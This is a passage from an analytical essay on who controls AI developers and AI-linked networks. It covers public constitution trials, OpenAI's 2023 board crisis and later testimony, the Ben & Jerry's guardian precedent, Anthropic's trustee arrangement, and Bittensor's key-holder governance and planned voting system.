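The PyTorch Foundation's board controls the budget and the brand, but the charter keeps it out of technical management. The board can remove the lead maintainer, who has overall charge of the code, only if four-fifths of its members agree. On a board of 15, four people could block the removal. The Linux Foundation holds the money, has the final say over its use and must approve changes to the charter. Board meetings are private by default, but anyone in the community can attend the monthly meetings of the PyTorch Foundation's technical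 council.

This arrangement is a sensible way for competitors to share software they all need, since none of them can easily take it over. It does nothing for people affected by the models that others train using PyTorch. Even a board made up of those people could do little, because the software's licence lets anyone use it for almost anything.

### Asking the public how a model should behave

Developers can also consult the public without making anyone a member. Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) saw promise in such trials by Meta and Anthropic. Their paper, *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, proposes levels for judging how democratically a developer makes decisions.

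Anthropic's 2023 trial concerned its "constitution", the written principles it uses to train Claude. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI system. They used Polis, the program Tang had promoted, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across the different groups of voters, and rewrote them as principles. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own.

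The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and making answers accessible. The model trained on it showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can use public input without making its model worse.

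The trial did not bind Anthropic to use the result. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the trial, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said at the start that the experiments would not be binding for now. In August 2025 it compared its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined or postponed others. The second exercise had a more direct effect than the grants, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

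### Turnout, sponsors and force

An open vote can attract very few people. In December 2012 Facebook asked its roughly one billion users to vote on changes to its policies, including one that would end such votes. About 669,000 took part, or 0.07%, and 88% of them opposed the changes. The result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of users had voted, so the company abolished the votes.

Supporters of citizens' assemblies would reply that a developer doesn't need everyone to vote. If it selects 1,000 people at random, their answers to a yes-or-no question will usually be within about three percentage points of the whole population's. It can also pay them and give them time to hear from experts. But people can refuse an invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject, which organisers can't correct for as easily as age, sex or region. A sample also represents only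 the population it comes from, and Anthropic's trial included nobody outside the United States.

Self-selection is a worse problem in membership organisations, because people join when they already care about the work. This matters less when the members do the work themselves. EleutherAI's volunteers, for instance, had a good claim to choose their own research projects, but a weaker claim to decide for strangers whether a model was safe to release.

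Sponsors' influence is harder to deal with than low turnout, because a randomly chosen panel can address low turnout but still needs funding. Having several sponsors helps, and so does multi-year funding. Open licences also offer some protection, because users who dislike a sponsor's plans can fork the project.

The most serious objection to the trials at Anthropic and OpenAI is that their results had no binding force. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people outside an AI company need to be able to challenge its decisions, which would require the capability to organise, a separation of powers and sources of information that the company doesn't control. Its proposals include collective bargaining and legal action over data. CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, a plan for 2024, called stronger labour movements necessary but left them outside its scope. This omission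 is significant because a union can impose costs on a developer that a survey can't.

A developer could give a public panel some power over its decisions without giving up control of the company. OpenAI's safety committee already has a contractual right to approve certain decisions. A developer could sign a similar contract with a randomly selected panel and promise to delay a release if the panel objected. The panel would need access to test results, staff who could explain them, and someone with legal standing to enforce the contract. It would also need a budget, which would most obviously come from the developer.

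## Can appointed stewards act against staff and investors?

A public panel that could delay a release would hold a weaker version of the power that OpenAI's directors used in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back and most of the directors had agreed to leave. This happened after about nine in ten employees threatened to quit and Microsoft offered them jobs, although no court had overruled the directors and no shareholders had voted them out.

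### Five days in November

At the time, a non-profit board that chose its own members ran OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors seem to have had a duty only to the mission. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. Every investor had received a notice that the mission outranked profit and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation."

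Three of the six directors were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The three non-executives needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever voted with them.

On Thursday 16 November the four of them signed the document removing Altman, according to The Verge (2026). They told him in a video call at noon on Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company the same day. That afternoon, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) quoted their public statement that Altman had been "not consistently candid". They said this had hindered their oversight but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer,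 interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. The directors also held brief talks about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended.

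On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company, along with colleagues from OpenAI, to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, three days after the board dismissed Altman, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, and Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

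On 22 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board, where Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Courthouse News reported that jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit later saw texts in which Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed new directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new board members lacked their predecessors' experience with AI safety.

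### What the directors knew

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. The summary said that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about safety, finances or the pace of development. It also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. The people who commissioned the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so the summary needs some support from other sources.

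Sworn evidence in Musk's case supports the criticism of the process. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked her claims with the others involved, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Although he was answering OpenAI's lawyer, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, his answers reflect poorly on him.

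The directors had reasons beyond the memo to distrust Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman had also told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later found it had approved only one. McCauley testified that the structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and Piedmont Exedra quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

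The WilmerHale summary treats trust and safety as more separate than they are. Particle News' *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review* reports Murati's testimony that Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed a review. A board that cannot trust what it is told about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model has alarmed it. Altman disputes the directors' view of him. Quartz (2026) reported his testimony that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors had given him little justification.

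### Did the structure fail, or did the directors?

One explanation is that the directors' power was never usable. OpenAI's value lay largely in its staff, who could resign and who depended on computing power that Microsoft supplied. Once Microsoft offered them jobs, they could have continued much the same work there, under a board that ordinary shareholders elect. The directors could have kept their seats but been left with almost no staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

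Murati's behaviour is the best evidence for this explanation. She had supplied many of the directors' reasons, so she didn't need a better public statement to understand them. She still backed Altman's return because she thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. According to Sarkari Forms, Campbell signed the staff letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. So the 700 signatures do not measure support for Altman, since even people who worried about safety could decide that giving in was the safest course.

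The other explanation is that the directors wasted a power that could have worked. They picked an interim chief executive without making sure she would support them. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors gave staff no examples. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, they heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors probably had a case to make. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a non-profit board should not accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was Musk's paid expert and assumed Musk's version of the facts, but the principle is hard to fault.

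Warning Microsoft or the senior managers before the vote would have been risky, because Altman could have found out and stopped the discussions. Sutskever thought Altman would find a way to do this if he heard about them, so he sent his memo only to the outside directors, by disappearing email. This risk does not explain why the directors stayed silent after the vote, although they may have wanted to protect Murati as a source.

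The directors' mistakes probably made their defeat faster and more complete. A good statement on Friday seems unlikely to have kept most employees at OpenAI once Microsoft had ensured they would lose almost nothing by leaving. But it might have persuaded enough of them for the board to negotiate better terms, such as an independent chair or more directors with a background in safety.

Blocking a release is probably easier than dismissing a leader, because employees face a delayed launch but don't lose their boss. OpenAI's safety committee met no pushback when it requested two delays, but a long halt would bring back the problem its board faced in 2023, since engineers who disagreed could take their ideas to a rival.

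### The ice cream precedent

Critics of appointed stewards usually say that they will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all push towards profit. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there, argue that stewards may also do too much. They use "guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They worry that guardians will hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended, a danger Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

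When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which independent directors held nine of the 11 seats and chose their own successors. These directors were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. According to the board, this arrangement worked at least once, in 2008, when Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont after the directors objected.

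In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Its directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled the lawsuit by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

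| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI in 2023 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What did the guardians control?** | Social mission and brand | The whole company | Election of most directors |
| **Who chose the chief executive?** | Unilever | The guardians | The company's directors |
| **Could investors remove the guardians?** | Not under the original terms | No | Yes, with a large enough supermajority |
| **What happened?** | Unilever got round them | Staff and investors forced most of them out | No public clash so far |

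Fried and Reiter make a weaker case for how much the dispute harmed Unilever than for how it backfired. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a short period in July 2021, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, and an article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but he had also failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK and had an activist investor on his board. The lawsuits and lost goodwill did harm Unilever, though nobody has separated that harm from the company's other troubles. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he discusses.

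The directors sued Unilever, which agreed in a settlement to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides then disagreed about which groups should receive the money. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. They have challenged the changes in court.

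*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues nearly the opposite, that the two-tier structure left the company's mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. The facts fit this reading at least as well. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a decision, but Unilever controlled the staff, the money and enough of the trademarks to undo it. Because the directors had too little power to carry out their decision, the case is poor support for giving guardians less power.

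### Should investors be able to end the arrangement?

Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI still has the problem it had in 2023, because investors have little power over the Foundation's directors. They doubt that the present directors will provoke another crisis, partly because those directors have seen what happened to their predecessors. They are concerned about unknown successors, because Ben & Jerry's had two fairly quiet decades before its own crisis.

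They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because of the stockholders' failsafe against the trustees, which they call a "kill switch". The trustees also had less power to begin with. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, some board decisions needed the support of either 61% of the directors or a particular investor-elected director. The trust's four seats out of seven come to 57%, which falls short of that threshold.

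The argument for a kill switch is mainly about deterrence. Guardians who know that investors can remove them will avoid decisions that nearly all investors would find unreasonable, so investors may never have to use the switch. Fried and Reiter expect that investors won't use it if humanity is really in danger, because investors would share the danger and fear public anger or government intervention. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that guardians could still push the company in their direction, but "they can't go too far."

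The objection is that investors would be judging a dispute about their own money. Danger from an AI model will seldom be obvious in advance. Suppose that trustees wanted to delay a model for six months, at a cost of $20 billion, because testers saw a 2% chance that it would help someone cause a disaster. Investors could sincerely call the trustees unreasonable, since the model would probably cause no such disaster. But most victims of a disaster would own no shares. If investors can overrule the trustees in a case like this, the protection is lost where it is most needed.

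Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and that they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that careful guardians at one or two companies would help much, because less careful rivals would take up whatever those companies gave up. Their case is stronger as advice to investors than as a guide to what the public should want. It also predates Anthropic's flotation, which probably made the switch depend on the founders' votes as well.

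A reasonable compromise would be for a vote to remove the trustees to take effect only after six months, during which the trustees could publish their reasons. Investors could still remove reckless trustees, but not in time to force through a particular release.

### What a steward needs

The directors who dismissed Altman had the legal authority to do so but little else they needed. They first needed information that did not come through him. The right to question employees and see the results of safety reviews would have let them test Murati's claims, and perhaps act on the GPT-4 approvals months earlier.

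A board also needs people who can check the allegations it receives. Sutskever said he had learned that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation", but part-time directors were badly placed to investigate. A few permanent staff and a law firm that answered only to the board could have interviewed the people named in the memo and given Altman a chance to reply. That would have made a leak more likely, but the directors could then have published findings instead of a sentence about Altman's candour.

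Stewards need money that the company cannot withhold. The Ben & Jerry's directors alleged that Unilever stopped paying them after they sued. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives its trust a modest sum for expenses, which works while relations are good. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer, but a serious dispute could reduce the value of its stake in the company just when it needed the money.

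Stewards' public explanations matter because employees and investors will judge a decision even without a legal right to do so. Stewards who expect resistance should have their evidence, a successor and answers to obvious questions ready before they announce the decision. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's safety committee is known to have a duty to explain decisions to the public, but their published rules don't prevent them from preparing to do so.

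The hardest condition for stewards to meet is independence from the people they supervise. In 2023 half of OpenAI's board worked for the company, and now most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Replacing them with outsiders would solve only part of the problem, because any steward of an AI developer depends on engineers whom rivals are eager to hire. Contracts with several suppliers of computing power would reduce the influence of any one investor. No contract can make employees stay, so stewards also need many of them to respect their judgement before a crisis begins.

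Only a dispute in which the stewards were well prepared could show whether the directors' mistakes or the organisation's structure mainly caused their defeat at OpenAI in 2023. For example, OpenAI's safety committee might investigate an important model, publish its reasons and halt the release for six months against management's wishes. If most of the staff stayed and the model remained unreleased, the directors' mistakes would look like the main cause of the 2023 defeat. If management forced the committee to back down, or the engineers rebuilt the model at a rival, the structure would be to blame. A delay that management willingly accepted would not settle the question. Anthropic would face a similar test if its trustees removed a director whom the founders wanted to keep.

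## Do token holders control the network they own? The case of Bittensor

In July 2026, people who owned TAO, the token of the Bittensor network, had no vote on the network's rules. Whoever held three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which created TAO, could change any of those rules. Token holders had no power comparable to that of OpenAI's directors, who dismissed their chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last.

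### How holders steer the money

Bittensor's blockchain pays out newly created TAO through subnets. Each subnet is a small market in one AI service, such as training models or supplying computing power, and is run by a team. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the chain pays both, as well as the subnet's owner. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in April.

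Since early 2025, each subnet has had its own token, called "alpha", which people can swap for TAO in a dedicated pool, as Bankless explained in *Bittensor's Huge Upgrade* when the system began. Since July 2026, the chain has divided new TAO between subnets by the recent average price of their alpha, with a penalty for subnets that destroy miners' rewards instead of paying them out, as Arbos explained in *The V431 Upgrade* (2026).

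Holders therefore have some collective power. If enough people buy a subnet's alpha, the price rises and the subnet receives more TAO, without any official's approval. This works rather like a continuous vote on funding in which people who judge badly lose money. But holders can only vote within the formula. Without a vote by holders, the July upgrade also removed a term that had cut the rewards of older subnets, which shifted income from newer subnets to older ones.

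### Who can change the rules

Bittensor's software includes an account called "sudo", which can do anything from adjusting a fee to replacing the whole program. At first a single key controlled it. Bittensor acknowledged in its early documentation that anyone who stole the key could take over the network, and described a safer arrangement in which a Triumvirate of three people would propose changes and a Senate of large validators would have to approve them by majority. An attacker would then have had to compromise a Triumvirate member and control most of the Senate.

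The Senate gave ordinary holders no vote, but it gave large validators a veto. That veto was gone by July 2026. According to *Governance*, a page of Bittensor's official documentation, developers had removed the Senate's voting code and there was "no on-chain voting today". The Triumvirate held sudo directly, through a multisig of three foundation keys. The page does not name the keyholders.

RaoFoundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)*, the release notes for the July upgrade, describes how the Triumvirate installs new software. An automated build system submits the upgrade and gives the first of two approvals. The Triumvirate's members then sign through their multisig, which gives the second approval, and the upgrade takes effect. The notes recommend that members rebuild the upgrade from its source code and compare the result byte for byte with the version they are signing.

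Outsiders can run the same comparison because the code is public. This protects well against someone getting the Triumvirate to approve altered software unknowingly, but it doesn't help a holder who understands an upgrade and dislikes it. The build system's approval can't replace a Senate either, because it checks where the software came from, not whether anybody wants it. The Triumvirate was still signing upgrades this way in late August, when the developers published RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*.

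### A founder without an office

Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, resigned as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February 2026. He said that not much would change and that he would join the same calls and write the same code, "just not with the same legal authority (and that's important)". The TAO Daily, a news site for Bittensor's community, reported this in *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* (the community knows Steeves as Const). It called the move a shift from a founder-led era to one led by the protocol.

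The resignation may not have made Steeves more accountable. A chief executive usually has a board to answer to and legal duties to the organisation, while a founder who gives up the job but keeps the influence has neither. In May he was still presenting the foundation's plans, which covered eight changes to the network and ended with the foundation dissolving itself. The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that Canadian lawyers had called the plan legally unusual, because chief executives are not supposed to want to destroy their own companies. Dissolving the foundation would spread its staff across other organisations and raise the question of who should hold its three keys.

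BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain infrastructure, reported that the foundation also transferred nine code repositories to a new entity called Latent 11 on 2 April. They included the tools that most people use to write programs for Bittensor or send it commands. BlockEden.xyz cites the code's new address but no announcement of the transfer. A company with a similar name, Latent Holdings, calls itself "Stewards of Bittensor" and credits its team with developing and maintaining most of the network's code. The two are probably connected. Token holders had no vote on appointing the people who maintain the code.

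BlockEden.xyz worried that one new organisation now controlled the only version of Bittensor's software, whereas Ethereum had at least five independent teams writing compatible programs. However, the two repositories it names contain tools for using the network, not the program that enforces its rules. By July the developers had replaced this arrangement, combining the chain, the tools and the documentation in one repository owned by RaoFoundation, an organisation on the code-hosting site GitHub that lists no public members.

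Both moves matter less than who can install the code. Whoever runs the repository decides what goes into the next version, but that version takes effect only after the Triumvirate signs it. BlockEden.xyz also reported that since February no central body had been able to override governance on the blockchain, but Bittensor's own documentation contradicts this.

### Covenant AI walks out

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's best-known subnets and used the network to train Covenant-72B, a large language model. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he said that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate and made changes "without process and without consensus". He also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, ending its power to moderate its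 own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing large token sales to pressure the company.

Steeves disputed each charge, and The TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* sets the claims and replies side by side. He said he had no special power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his alpha because the subnets were not running, and that this reduced their payments just as anyone else's sales would have. He also said that he had only temporarily stopped Dare from deleting critical posts, and that Dare had closed his own channel. Steeves put the sales at less than 1% of his investment in the three subnets. Fish, the owner of another subnet, defended Steeves but put them at roughly 5% of Steeves's holdings.

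Even if all of Steeves's denials are true, they leave him with considerable influence over the subnets. A holder with enough alpha can cut a subnet's income by selling, without a privileged key. Steeves could also overrule a subnet's owner in that owner's own chat channel, two months after giving up his legal authority. According to Fish, Steeves had built the first versions of two of the three subnets and given Dare the key to one of them for free. Whatever the rules are, a team may not feel independent of the founder if it owes its start to him and part of its income to his decision not to sell.

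Dare did not prove his central charge, that Steeves personally controlled the Triumvirate, but his broader point was right. Three months later, Bittensor's documentation confirmed that the Triumvirate could change anything and that nobody else had a vote. The TAO Daily found that even harsh critics of Dare's exit accepted that his governance concerns had some validity.

TAO's price fell 15% within two hours, from $338 to $285, according to The Block. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reported a later low near $253, a fall of about 25% that erased almost $900 million of market value. The price had recovered to about $270, or 20% below where it started, by the time The Defiant published its report. Published figures for the drop differ mostly because they were taken at different times.

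Holders of Covenant's own subnet tokens did much worse. The alpha token of Templar, its subnet for training models, lost almost 63% in a day. Dare seems to have sold before most of them could. The TAO Daily found records of two transfers worth about 37,200 TAO in total, or more than $10 million, from a wallet that community members had identified as his. The Defiant said on 10 April that nobody had independently verified the allegation and that Dare had not responded to it. Advocates of token voting say that people who lose an argument can protect themselves by selling. If the allegation is true, Dare was able to do so before most other holders because he knew about the announcement first.

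### Taking over a subnet with locked tokens

Steeves responded within hours. He wrote that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership", so that investors could see well in advance whether a subnet's owner was preparing to sell. The idea partly revived an earlier plan. According to The TAO Daily, the original design for subnet tokens included letting alpha holders elect the team that ran each subnet, but the developers postponed this to give owners more control in the early stages.

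In the version Steeves presented in mid-April, people would lock alpha for months or years and earn a "conviction" score that fell to zero as the lock ran out. Every 30 days, each subnet would pass to whoever had the highest average score. BlockEden.xyz reported that he wanted to start with the three subnets Covenant had abandoned.

The version that went live in July works differently. Someone who locks alpha chooses a candidate, who receives the conviction, so small holders can combine behind one person. Once a subnet is more than a year old and conviction passes a threshold, the candidate with the most conviction becomes its owner and receives the owner's share of its rewards. Under a lock with no end date, conviction builds up gradually. If L is the amount of alpha locked, then after t days:

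conviction = L × (1 − e^(−t ÷ 43))

Conviction reaches about 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. At first the threshold was 10% of the subnet's outstanding alpha, counting everyone's conviction together. In August the developers raised it to 18% and required a candidate to reach it alone, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*. At the July rates, supporters who locked 20% of the eligible alpha would need about 99 days to get their candidate past 18%, and supporters who locked 40% would need about 26 days.

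The current owner has a large advantage because alpha locked in the owner's favour counts in full immediately. An owner can wait while a challenger builds up conviction for three months, then lock slightly more alpha on the last day. Challengers also need money. Templar's alpha was worth roughly $55 million after the April crash, so a fifth of it would have cost at least $11 million, and buying that much would have pushed up the price.

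Even so, this gives token holders a way to remove the person in charge of a subnet, though not of the whole network. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity have no such power. The three members of the Triumvirate still set the threshold and the speed at which conviction grows, so holders who lock their tokens for months are relying on them not to change the terms. The developers changed the threshold within weeks of the system starting. The first upgrade, in May, recorded conviction but let nobody use it to take over a subnet, and The TAO Daily reported that a separate sudo transaction would have to switch takeovers on.

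### How the planned system would work

Bittensor's developers have designed a replacement for sudo. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes four groups with a part in each decision.

| Group | Seats | Who would fill them | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposers** | Up to 20 | People appointed through the governance system itself | Submit proposals |
| **Triumvirate** | 3 | People appointed in the same way | Approve a proposal, with two votes, within seven days |
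| **Building** | 16 | Owners of the subnets with the highest alpha prices, excluding subnets under 180 days old | Review what the Triumvirate approves |
| **Economic** | 16 | Large validators with the biggest holdings, averaged over time | Review what the Triumvirate approves |

A proposal would fail if two Triumvirate members rejected it or if seven days passed without two approvals. Otherwise it would go to the two reviewing groups, which would vote together over 24 hours, or up to 48 if objections accumulated. If at least 75% of them approved, the chain would carry out the proposal at once, and if at least 51% objected, the chain would cancel it. If neither threshold was reached, the proposal would take effect when the voting period ended.

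These percentages would be of all eligible reviewers, including those who don't vote. The developer l0r1s explains this in *Governance* (2025), the description accompanying l0r1s's governance code, which was added to the project's development version on 9 June 2026. The chain would record who could vote when the review opened and calculate the percentages from that number throughout. With 32 reviewers, 17 would have to object to stop a proposal and 24 would have to approve to speed it up.

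Not voting would therefore count in the proposal's favour. If only 20 of the 32 reviewers voted and 16 of them objected, the proposal would go ahead, because the objectors would be four-fifths of the voters but only half of the reviewers.

Neither reviewing group could block a proposal by itself. If the Triumvirate approved a plan to cut subnet owners' rewards and pay validators more, all 16 owners could object and still be one vote short, so they would need to persuade a validator to vote against higher pay for validators. This rule prevents one group from vetoing every change that costs it money, but it lets the Triumvirate decide the outcome when the two groups oppose each other.

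Someone who qualified for both groups with the same account would have only one vote, which would reduce the numbers needed.

| Different accounts with a seat | Objections needed to cancel | Approvals needed to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 | 24 |
| 28 | 15 | 21 |
| 24 | 13 | 18 |
| 16 | 9 | 12 |

The system would count accounts rather than people. Someone who owned two successful subnets through one account would get one seat, but could apparently get two by using separate accounts.

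Reviewers could veto changes but could not propose them or dismiss a member of the Triumvirate. Replacing a member would require a proposal approved by two of the three Triumvirate members, so any two could keep each other in place indefinitely. The present key holders would presumably appoint the first proposers, because whoever controls sudo at the start makes those appointments.

The plan has improved since l0r1s published an earlier draft, *Governance V1* (2025). In that draft, the foundation would have controlled most of the proposers, and the reviewers' initial waiting period would have lasted one hour. The documentation now describes the proposers as about 20 community members. l0r1s also promised in the draft to add elections for the Triumvirate in a later phase, but the code l0r1s merged in June still has appointed members.

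### What an ordinary holder could do

Most TAO holders would have no vote at any stage of this system, either on who the proposers were or on what they submitted, although Taostats' *Governance* (2026) calls it "a community, democratic process". People outside the group of proposers would have to pitch their ideas to somebody inside it.

Token holders could influence who sat among the reviewers only through where they put their money. Buying a subnet's alpha would raise the token's price and might help the subnet's owner win a Building seat. People can also stake TAO with a validator on the root network, a part of Bittensor that spreads their stake's earnings across subnets. Validators need enough stake to get a place on the root network, and only those with a place can compete for Economic seats. The ranking counts the alpha held across a validator's accounts, which may include tokens that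 other people have staked there.

This is a weak kind of representation because people usually choose a validator for its returns. Nearly half of all TAO was on the root network in July 2026, so a lot of political weight could go to validators chosen for that reason. One commenter on l0r1s's draft raised this objection and suggested letting holders stake with one person and give their governance vote to another, but the merged version doesn't allow this. Economic seats may not be very competitive either, since Value the Markets counted just over 20 core validator teams for 16 places.

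Reviewers would also decide matters in which they had a direct interest. Steeves said in May that once the system was running, proposers could vote to stop payments to subnets that were clearly abusing the network. Dare had accused him of doing much the same informally. A formal process would be an improvement, but a subnet's rivals could be among its judges. The same commenter wanted accusers to publish their evidence, the accused team to have time to respond and a right of appeal, and any suspension to expire unless voters renewed it. Those suggestions are closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than the planned system is, because they would require somebody to explain a decision as well as win a vote on it.

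### The case for keeping the keys

One can reasonably argue for leaving new software under the control of a few people who understand it. Bittensor listed 11 numbered upgrades in July and August 2026. They fixed past errors in the accounting for alpha, among other faults, and the July release closed a security hole in the network's crowdfunding code. Publishing a security repair and then waiting a day for 32 people to consider it would alert attackers to the weakness before it was fixed.

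The rules for taking over subnets illustrate the benefits of speed. One August upgrade, accidentally or deliberately, made takeovers cheaper, and the next undid this by raising the threshold to 18%. If holders had needed weeks to agree on the correction, somebody might have seized a subnet at a discount in the meantime. Steeves also delivered lock-based ownership about three months after promising it, which few organisations run by committee could match.

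But many of the summer's changes were not repairs. The Triumvirate installed a new formula for dividing TAO between subnets, and later a rule that sharply reduced payments to subnets whose prices fell below a certain level. These changes decided who should get paid, which technical expertise alone cannot settle. They were not urgent either, and the teams that stood to lose had a good claim to be heard first.

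A network could let the key holders install urgent repairs that would expire after a month unless the reviewers confirmed them, while always requiring a vote on changes to payments. In May, Steeves said the planned system would move quickly on routine matters and slowly on structural ones. The code that l0r1s merged sends every privileged change through the same two stages, although reviewers could speed up the ones they agreed were urgent.

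The argument is also weak because the key holders decide when the software is mature enough to do without them. Developers can always point to another upcoming major upgrade as a reason to wait. Anthropic at least set a deadline for giving its trustees a majority of the board. Bittensor has given target dates for its new system, but has made no commitment that takes effect if the foundation misses them.

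### Had central control ended by December 2026?

The clearest sign that central control had ended would be the removal of sudo. l0r1s's draft proposed running the new system alongside sudo at first, then disabling sudo by a governance vote in the final phase. While both exist, the Triumvirate could use sudo to install something that reviewers had cancelled. Ending central control would also require filling the reviewers' seats because, according to Learn Bittensor, the review stage adds no check on the Triumvirate until they are full. That would take time, since validators need about 30 days of recorded holdings to qualify.

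Another sign would be a change in who operates the computers that run the blockchain. The TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reported that the foundation planned to spread this work gradually across several organisations. If a few allied operators still ran the computers, they could refuse to run any software version they disliked, whatever the reviewers had decided. Holders would also have better evidence of a real transfer of power if reviewers cancelled a proposal that Steeves publicly supported, or if a Triumvirate member lost their seat against their will.

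None of this seems to have happened by early December. In May Steeves had promised the new governance system for the summer. *Governance* (2026), a draft of the documentation last edited on 19 June, described it as "live as of June 24th, 2026", although Taostats had written eight days earlier that the code was not final and had not reached the developers' test network. The official plan, updated on 3 August, still carried a warning that the system was not running on the main network.

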